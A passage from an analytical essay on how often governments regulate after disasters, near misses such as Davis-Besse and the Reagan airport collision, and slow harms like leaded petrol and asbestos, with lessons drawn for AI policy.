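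The response to the Equifax breach raises the same problem. In May 2018 Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files. A freeze makes it harder for thieves to borrow in someone else's name. The change helped victims but did not make companies protect data better, and it was part of a law that mainly loosened banking rules.

| Event | Federal law against the main failure within two years | Any related binding change within two years |
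|---|---|---|
| East Palestine derailment | No | Yes: federal rules on crews and breathing equipment |
| Sandy Hook shooting | No | Yes: gun laws in New York and Connecticut |
| Equifax breach | No | Yes: free credit freezes |

The same three events give a response rate of 0% or 100%, depending on what counts as a response.

Most of the usual examples also come from rich democracies, above all the United States. Writers often cite the American right-to-know law of October 1986 as a response to the Bhopal gas leak, although India, where the leak happened, had passed its own Environment (Protection) Act that May. This bias could make the response rate look either too high or too low. Elections and a free press put pressure on governments to act, but the American system gives opponents many chances to block a law, as the Senate vote after Sandy Hook shows.

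Authoritarian governments can respond quickly too. In September 2008 the Chinese public learned that milk powder containing the industrial chemical melamine had made babies ill, eventually about 300,000 of them. China adopted a food safety law five months later. As with the American drug law of 1938, a draft was already before the legislature when the disaster happened, in this case since December 2007. One example cannot show how often China responds to disasters, so predicting Chinese AI policy would require a separate count of Chinese cases.

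### Two lists from the AI debate

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists 12 cases from other technologies, ranging from Three Mile Island to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. It defines a warning sign as an event that increases concern about a type of existential risk, but acknowledges that some of its cases do not involve such a risk. It gives no rule for choosing among the events that fit the definition. Its introduction also says that the policies enacted after warning signs shape an industry for decades, which would lead a compiler to look for events that were followed by policies.

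AI Impacts credits ten of the 12 cases with some effect on policy. The exceptions are extreme weather and the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Stricter or narrower counting rules change the result:

| Counting rule | Cases with a response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy result | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Binding responses only | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Binding responses, with cases that share a result merged | 7 of 10 | 70% |
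| Binding responses to sudden accidents only | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The second row leaves out a 1964 scandal over cancer research on elderly patients, for which the page lists only hearings, lawsuits and new hospital review committees. The third row merges two pairs of cases, each with a shared result. Mad cow disease and Dolly both led to the European restrictions on genetically modified crops, and two other scandals over medical research both led to the National Research Act of 1974. The sudden accidents in the last row are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Exxon Valdez spill.

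The list also treats extreme weather as a single case. Listing storms and floods separately, as the 85-country study of disaster policy did, would add thousands of cases, many of them probably failures. The page names the Vienna Convention, an ozone treaty, as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments adopted the convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the page also lists, did come afterwards.

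Nobody can tell the true response rate from the list. It has ten successes and two failures, which are odds of 5 to 1. If a success was 4.5 times as likely as a failure to get onto the list, as in the illustrative example, the true rate would be about 53%. If it was 45 times as likely, the true rate would be 10%. AI Impacts presents its cases as examples and warns that it studied some of them less thoroughly than others, so it would be a mistake to use them as a sample.

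The comparison of historical crises that proposed five conditions for an international agreement deliberately included cases with different amounts of cooperation, so it cannot show how often crises lead to cooperation. Similarly, a medical study that compares 100 patients who have a disease with 100 who do not can show what the patients with the disease have in common, but not how common the disease is, because the researchers chose the number in each group.

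Three of that comparison's four main cases (Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19) ended in a binding treaty, a rate of 75%. It also discusses Fukushima, the 2003 SARS epidemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. SARS led governments to revise the binding International Health Regulations, while the other two brought no new binding agreement. Adding all three lowers the rate to four out of seven, or 57%. The comparison also favoured cases that come up often in AI debates, which brings back the bias towards famous events.

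### How to count without choosing the answer

A researcher can avoid most of these errors by making the main decisions before looking at what governments did.

1. **Fix the threshold for an event.** It should depend on harm, or on harm that nearly happened, and not on news coverage. A study of rail accidents could include every release of hazardous material that forced at least 500 people to leave their homes.
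2. **List every event that qualifies.** The best source is a register that somebody keeps for another purpose, such as an accident database. The researcher also sets the countries and years in advance.
3. **Define the outcome and the time limit.** The definition says which level of government counts, whether the measure must address the cause, and what to do when one law follows several events. The researcher also records how far any bill or rule had advanced on the day of the event.
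4. **Keep the failures.** Events with no response stay in the count. Recent events stay in too, but only for the time that has passed so far.
5. **Compare with periods or places without an event.** Governments pass some laws anyway.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 accidents qualify and a relevant law follows ten of them within two years, a response rate of 25%. If such a law also appears in 15% of similar two-year periods without an accident, accidents are associated with a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of a law. A forecast of whether a law will follow an accident within two years should start from the 25%, and an estimate of how much difference the accident makes should start from the 10 points.

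### What remains uncertain with few cases

Even with good rules for choosing cases, a small number of events gives an imprecise base rate. If four out of four accidents led to a binding response, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 100%. If ten out of 40 did, the interval still runs from about 13% to 41%. Both intervals assume that the events are independent and that the true rate stays constant. Accidents that reach the same Congress a few months apart are not independent, and the rate may change when another party takes control.

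A lower threshold gives the researcher more events, but most of the additions will be minor accidents, which are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a severe one. Including other industries also enlarges the sample, but it combines events that produce very different politics, such as oil spills and school shootings. The researcher can publish the rate for several thresholds and industries so that readers see how much it changes. Past disasters can't show which of those industries an AI accident would most resemble, so someone still has to judge that.

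## Near misses: events that could have killed but did not

Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers near misses, but a count of deadly disasters leaves them out. Near misses matter for AI because some alarming incidents, such as the 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, kill nobody. If governments reliably act on near misses, they could restrict dangerous AI systems before a disaster.

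### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In their first study, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a manager who had hurried an unmanned spacecraft to launch without investigating a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the craft kept working only because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the craft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the loss.

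In a second set of experiments, people chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on how often such storms wreck a rover, but one group also read that their rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. That group felt safer and was more likely to drive.

Some reassurance after a near miss can be reasonable when the risk is unknown. Suppose each storm wrecks either 40% or 5% of rovers, and both rates seem equally likely at first, so the expected risk is 22.5%. A rover has a 22% chance of surviving three storms at the higher rate and an 86% chance at the lower one. Three escapes therefore make the lower rate about four times as likely as the higher one and cut the expected risk to 12%. But if people already know the failure rate, as in the experiment, three escapes give them no reason to think the risk is lower.

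The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, people are reassured when a hurricane leaves their house undamaged, but they take it as a warning when a tree falls on a neighbour's empty car.

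People also differ in which of these interpretations they tend to choose. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that predicted their reactions to an imaginary near miss. For real decisions, Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse.

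These studies examined individuals, most of them making hypothetical choices. They give a plausible reason why officials might ignore a near miss, but cannot show how often governments do.

### The reactor at Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, asked operators to check reactor lids for a kind of cracking that workers had found at a plant in South Carolina. It wanted the plants most at risk to finish their checks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision.

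In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of a nuclear reactor. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps to keep the core from melting.

The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years. In February 2003 it ordered operators of all reactors of the same general type to inspect their lids. The near miss produced a binding but narrow response within a year, and Congress passed no new safety law. The NRC's failure came earlier, when it let the plant keep running despite knowing that the lid might be cracked. A relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, and nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island about it when the same thing happened there 18 months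 later.

### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the maximum permitted height would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

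The NTSB then counted how often planes and helicopters had come close to each other before. The figures come from two datasets, and in each the larger count includes the smaller one.

| Distance between plane and helicopter | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |
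| Up to 1,000 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018–February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Up to 500 feet, on the same routes | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 |

KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reports that the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the first period. That is one encounter of the widest kind for about every 62 take-offs and landings.

People at the airport had recognised the danger long before the collision. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. A group of controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years without success. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term only for places on the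 ground.

The FAA's automated system for spotting risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of these events as a near collision. Congress, whose members use the airport regularly, was not alarmed either. In May 2024 it added five daily round trips to the airport's schedule, over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland.

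If each of the 15,214 encounters counts as a near miss, the response rate was almost zero. But most would not qualify as potential focusing events, because the public never heard of them and officials had not added them up.

### What changed after the deaths

The FAA closed the airspace to most helicopters immediately after the collision. It removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts on 13 March 2025 and made the restrictions permanent on 23 January 2026. The FAA's *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) bases the permanent rule on the agency's general powers over airspace and safety, so the FAA could have closed the route when the controllers first asked.

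Congress took longer. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025 (DLA Piper, *Sunset above the clouds*, 2026). The House voted 264 to 133 in favour on 24 February 2026, but under a procedure that required two-thirds, so the bill failed by one vote (AAAE, *ROTOR Act Fails in House*, 2026). In April the House passed its own version by 396 to 10. In November negotiators settled the terms for civilian aircraft but were still arguing about the military (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026).

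They announced a full agreement on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the collision. Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that Congress had not yet voted on it, but congressional leaders expected to include it in a large year-end package. A law signed by 29 January 2027 would fall within a two-year limit.

The bill would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB calculated that this equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board had asked the FAA to require such equipment on air tours in busy areas. The FAA replied in November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, that its existing requirements were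 adequate. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agreement sets a 2031 deadline, so the compliance lag would be much longer than the enactment lag.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) highlights another provision, which would limit when military aircraft can fly without broadcasting their position. The Army helicopter had not been broadcasting, but the NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision. Controllers could see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast. The provision will become more useful as more aircraft carry receivers.

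### The laboratory incidents of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria that staff had failed to kill. About 75 workers might have been exposed, but none fell ill. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. Days later the CDC revealed that another of its laboratories had accidentally mixed a dangerous bird flu virus into a sample of a milder one and shipped it. The agency closed two laboratories and stopped shipments from its high-security ones.

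On 17 October, about four months after the anthrax incident, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit. It asked researchers who already had such funding to stop their experiments voluntarily. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review process for individual projects.

None of the three incidents involved this kind of research. Scientists had been arguing about it since 2011, when two teams reported making bird flu spread between ferrets. Critics used the incidents to argue that even the best laboratories make mistakes. Ebola may also have made an epidemic easier to imagine, because doctors had diagnosed the first case in the United States on 30 September.

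It is debatable whether the pause counts as a binding response, because it applied to federal funding but did not make the experiments illegal, and privately funded work could continue. It still came faster than the response to COVID-19, which Soares used as evidence that warnings do not work. President Trump did not order another pause in funding for such dangerous research until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

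### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. A Soviet missile killed an American pilot, but the nuclear war that both governments feared did not happen. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which was working by the end of August.

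That August they also signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis helped to revive an existing proposal. The hotline dealt with a weakness the crisis had exposed, while the treaty reduced radioactive fallout but would have done little to prevent another confrontation. Both countries went on testing underground.

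One of the most dangerous moments had no influence on either agreement. On 27 October, while American ships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. American officials did not know the submarine carried one, and the incident became widely known only decades later.

### Why some near misses led to action

| Near miss | Did decision-makers feel exposed? | Could they act without a new law? | Was the harm easy to picture? |
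|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, before the hole was found | No | Yes | No |
| Reagan airport, before the collision | No | Yes | Yes, for the controllers |
| Laboratories, 2014 | Yes, mainly to blame | Yes | Yes |
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes, to death | Yes for the hotline; the treaty needed the Senate | Yes |

Officials could respond quickly in 2014 because they already had the powers to do so, but the NRC and the FAA had such powers too. The clearest difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev could have died in the war they avoided, and health officials had to explain accidents in their own laboratories. Officials who flew from Reagan airport were also in danger but apparently did not feel it.

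The other difference is how easily people could imagine the disaster. Live anthrax among unprotected workers looks like a disaster that almost happened, while an ordinary landing a few hundred feet from a helicopter can look like proof that the system works, especially after thousands of similar landings. This fits the experiments, but the three conditions come from the same four cases they explain.

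If the pattern holds for AI, governments would be more likely to respond to one dramatic near miss witnessed by officials who can order a model withdrawn than to thousands of failures known only to a developer's engineers.

### Reporting systems that correct problems routinely

Aviation also has a way to learn from near misses that does not depend on alarming politicians. It began with a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

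The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most mistakes that pilots disclosed. Many pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, agreed to collect the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Analysts remove identifying details from the reports and alert the FAA or others to hazards. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

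A near-miss reporting system works only if somebody acts on the reports. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls near Reagan airport through several schemes, including NASA's, and controllers filed 520 safety reports about the airport through another scheme between 2011 and 2023. Yet helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The NTSB has now asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and tell everyone involved while the details are still available.

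## Harms that build up slowly without a single event

Officials did not add up the close encounters near Reagan airport until a collision had killed 67 people. Some technologies never cause a sudden disaster like that, but harm people over years or decades. Researchers can estimate how many people these technologies have made ill, but often cannot tell whose illnesses they caused. Examples include leaded petrol, tobacco, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually regulated all four, mostly after far longer delays than those that followed sudden disasters.

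### The leaded petrol deaths of 1924

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors already knew that lead is a poison that builds up in the body. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had seriously considered the question but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl".

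Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports that five workers died in late October 1924 at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and that 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Kovarik's *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005) counts seven deaths there and at least twelve at two other plants. New York newspapers covered the story heavily for days. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned leaded gasoline. In May 1925, after a one-day conference called by the Surgeon General, the Ethyl Corporation suspended production and sales.

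A researcher who counted binding responses within two years would record Bayway as a success, even though sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926, after a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" that January for prohibiting it. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. From about 1930, roughly 90% of American petrol contained lead.

The dead were factory workers who had handled the concentrated chemical, so the companies could present the danger as a problem of factory discipline. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on lead poisoning, answered that even if a company might control conditions in a factory, nobody could control them across a whole country. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would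 be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awaken to the situation".

The industry also controlled most of the research. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and by August 1924 the contract let the Ethyl Corporation approve papers before publication. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the bureau announced that the public was in no danger. The expert committee was more independent, but it had only seven months and tested only 252 people, including drivers who had used leaded petrol for two years. According to Kovarik, it estimated street exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test instead of measuring the air.

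The committee warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged Congress to fund further government studies. Congress did not fund them, and for about 40 years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. Kehoe held that blood lead levels below 80 micrograms per decilitre were harmless to adults. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, cite recent research linking levels of 5 micrograms or less to neurological damage.

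### American limits and the end of leaded petrol

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe in 1965. While measuring lead in meteorites to date the Earth, he had kept finding contamination from the modern environment. He calculated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, which contradicted Kehoe's claim that people had always carried similar amounts in their bodies.

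The United States began regulating lead in petrol largely to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Carmakers planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut three other pollutants by 90%. In January 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore ordered the oil industry to make unleaded petrol widely available. That November it also limited lead in petrol on health grounds because, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium, it feared that someone would invent a converter that lead did not damage. EPA (1973) estimated that the limits would cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

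The Ethyl Corporation sued over the EPA's limits on lead in petrol. A panel of federal judges set the limits aside in late 1974, but the full appeals court restored them in 1976 and held that the EPA could act without first proving actual harm. In 1926, the experts had expected opponents of leaded petrol to supply that proof.

EPA (1985) announced a further 90% cut in the lead in petrol from January 1986. The agency's experts expected it to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone (Wilson 1985, *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*), but no parent could know whether their child was one of them. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in January 1996. By then the average lead level in young American children's blood had fallen from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre to 3.6. Leaded petrol was still on sale in 117 countries in 2002 (UNEP 2021, *Era of leaded petrol over*). Algeria was the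 last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

### Tobacco and asbestos

In 1950 separate British and American studies found that lung cancer was much more common among smokers. The tobacco companies set up their own research committee in 1954 and used it to argue that whether smoking caused the disease was still an open question. In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Officials released the advisers' report on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers. The thalidomide story in 1962 was also deliberately timed for public attention.

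Congress required a warning on cigarette packets in 1965, but the same law barred the Federal Trade Commission for four years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the power to do so, and Congress did not grant that power until June 2009.

British officials documented lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930, and in 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported high cancer rates among American insulation workers. The United States limited workers' exposure in 1971. The EPA began work on a ban in 1979, according to Casebriefs' *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, and banned most asbestos products in July 1989. In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban because the EPA had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and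 Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* show that the ban survived for new uses and a few existing products, such as flooring felt.

The ruling also discouraged other bans. Rothschild (2024) notes that the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the asbestos rule, was long considered a dead letter. Congress relaxed the legal test in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, though it gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert.

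That ban is still in force. The Trump administration considered revising it in 2025 but decided against it that July. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because none of the challengers had standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles someone to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The court did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and another of its panels had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier that year.

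Some of the challengers wanted a stronger ban, and they failed partly because they relied on statistics to show injury. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that a union pointed to thousands of exposed workers but named none of them. Firefighters cited data showing that they get mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, at twice the usual rate. The court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative.

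### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. They had a chemical argument and laboratory data, but nobody had yet observed ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but it opposed further limits.

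In May 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over their Antarctic station had thinned by more than a third. The thinning had taken years, but the public and most officials learned of it at once, and satellite maps soon showed it as a hole. The discovery therefore had much of the effect of a focusing event. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production and use by 1998. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

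The ozone hole's contribution to the treaty is uncertain. The Vienna Convention on ozone predated the discovery, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the 1987 talks relied on global models and never discussed Antarctica. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The discovery probably made political leaders more willing to accept a treaty, even if the negotiators did not use it as evidence.

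DuPont changed its position on CFCs in two steps. In September 1986, facing the prospect of stricter rules in the United States alone, it accepted international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. In early March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Later that month, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also falling over populated regions, the company promised to phase them out.

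The prospect of regulation helped to produce DuPont's alternatives to CFCs. In 1986 the company had no commercial replacement for most uses and said it would need about five years and a market. Customers had little reason to buy a more expensive chemical until governments restricted CFCs. The comparison of historical crises that proposed five conditions for treaties is therefore wrong to attribute DuPont's change of position to profitable alternatives it had already developed.

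### Years from evidence to rule

| Harm | Credible evidence | First federal limit in the US | Years | Later rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Expert warnings, 1925 | Limits on lead, 1973 | 48 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 71 |
| Tobacco | Cancer studies, 1950 | Warning labels, 1965 | 15 | Product regulation, 2009 | 59 |
| Asbestos | Study of insulation workers, 1964 | Workplace limit, 1971 | 7 | Chrysotile ban, 2024 | 60 |
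| CFCs | Chemical hypothesis, 1974 | Ban in most spray cans, 1978 | 4 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |

The median time to a first limit is 11 years, compared with 19 months for the twelve disasters and laws in the earlier table. Both tables leave out harms that governments never regulated. The lags also depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from Patterson's paper would cut the first lag for leaded petrol from 48 years to eight, and counting from the 1930 report on asbestos would make the wait for the chrysotile ban 94 years.

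### What took the place of a disaster

Better measurement helped most with lead. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected baby teeth, which store a record of past exposure, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background. A national survey then found that Americans' blood lead had fallen between 1976 and 1980 along with the use of lead in petrol. The EPA had considered relaxing its limits on lead in petrol in 1982 but tightened them instead. Tobacco producers, by contrast, held off product regulation for 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, despite strong evidence.

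Lawsuits did more in these cases because they opened the companies' files. Minnesota's case against the tobacco industry in the 1990s made millions of pages public, and many showed that executives had privately accepted what they denied in public. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion and to restrict their advertising. Asbestos manufacturers had faced thousands of claims after the Fifth Circuit upheld an award against them in 1973 for failing to warn an insulation worker. American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 50,000 in 1991. Workplace limits contributed, but most of this fall came without a ban, much as utilities cancelled reactors after Three Mile Island though no law required it.

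A cheap alternative makes a rule easier to accept, but only if it suits an influential company. Ethanol prevented engine knock, as lead did, and General Motors had studied it since 1916, yet its executives told the 1925 conference that nothing could replace lead. Kovarik attributes their claim to the profits they expected from a product they controlled. By the 1970s General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation and needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters.

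States and cities can act while the national government does not. Oregon voted to ban CFC spray cans in 1975, three years before the federal rule, and Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984. Local bans on smoking in workplaces and restaurants spread for decades before the 2009 federal tobacco law. State and local rules give companies a reason to seek a single national standard, but the companies may ask for a weak one. The 1965 cigarette law, for example, barred states from requiring their own warnings on packets.

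### Slow harms regulated without a crisis

Governments sometimes regulate a slow harm without a dramatic event. A study of six American cities published in 1993 linked fine soot to earlier death. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, and after a health charity sued it for missing a deadline, the agency set its first standard for these particles in 1997. It tightened the standard again in 2024. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the Trump administration abandon the new limit (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*).

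The legal duty to review the evidence prompted the government to act, as a disaster might otherwise have done. But Congress had created that duty after decades of concern about air pollution, caused partly by deadly smogs in Pennsylvania and London.

Lead paint is an older example. Much of Europe and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, while the United States did not ban it for interiors until 1971. The early bans were mainly meant to protect painters, but they also protected children who would have chewed the paint. Painters could not work safely with lead paint, so protecting them meant changing the product. Companies selling leaded petrol, by contrast, could make their factories safer and keep selling the same fuel.

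### AI harms that may build up gradually

In an analysis of possible AI warning shots, researchers who want to halt superintelligence development list suddenness as one condition for an effective warning. Without it, they expect "frog boiling", in which people get used to each small change. Their examples include police drones that drop tear gas, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and robot assaults in Ukraine, which the press covered as defence-industry news. They think AI-aided cyberattacks could likewise become more frequent and severe without any one attack standing out. The cyberattack prediction is only a forecast, but it closely resembles Henderson's prediction about lead.

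Job losses, declining skills among people who rely on AI, and psychological effects on heavy chatbot users could all build up slowly without a single event. Deaths linked to chatbots have given the psychological effects some identifiable victims. Bayway suggests that rules written for the most visible cases, such as users in a suicidal crisis, could leave a slower effect on millions of others unexamined.

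Such effects would also be harder to measure than lead. Ice cores and teeth preserved a record of past exposure, so scientists could reconstruct it decades later. No comparable record will exist of how well people reasoned or wrote before they used AI unless somebody tests them now. AI companies also hold most of the records of how people use their products.

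## How long post-disaster regulation lasts

A law passed after a disaster can stay in force for decades while its effect shrinks. Congress has never repealed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. But Congress has exempted many banks from parts of the act and nearly halved the funding limit of an agency the act created. Regulators also never adopted the rules that one section called for. A search for repealed laws would miss most of this rollback.

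| Form of rollback | Needs a vote in Congress? | Example from Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or exemption by law | Yes | A 2018 law freed most banks with under $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule |
| Weaker rules | No | Regulators relaxed the Volcker rule's limits on trading in 2019 |
| Delay | No | Agencies drafted limits on bankers' bonuses in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither version |
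| Lost funding | Usually | A 2025 law cut the consumer bureau's funding limit by 46% |
| Weak enforcement | No | The consumer bureau dropped cases it had brought |

### How often voters and legislatures reverse themselves

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa studied later repeals of provisions in landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006, and summarised the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). The chance that a law loses a provision rises for about ten years (five Congresses) after it passes, then falls. Later periods of divided government reduce that chance by about 25%.

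Losing one provision counts as a repeal, so a long law is more likely than a short one to count as repealed. Ragusa used his model to estimate a 69% chance that at least one provision of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, would be repealed in 2013–2014 if Republicans won full control of government. He attributed the high figure largely to the law's length, which he guessed at 1,300 provisions.

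Ragusa later wrote in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years. In the 2010 results, the risk was highest at about ten years, so a law is not safe from repeal once it reaches that age.

Party politics also affects when laws are repealed. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, examined major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals were most common when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long period in opposition. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208% increase). Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

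In 1999 that Republican Congress repealed the core of Glass-Steagall, the 1933 law that had separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. The law was 66 years old, so the ten-year pattern does not always hold. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, had begun the rollback in the 1980s by loosening the law's restrictions, and the repeal completed it.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied whether passing a policy makes a lasting difference or only brings forward a change that would have happened anyway. He followed more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums since 1900. A policy that gets 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same support as one that gets 49.5%, so later differences between narrow winners and narrow losers are mostly due to the result itself. Passage raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40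 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, some of which passed at a later attempt.

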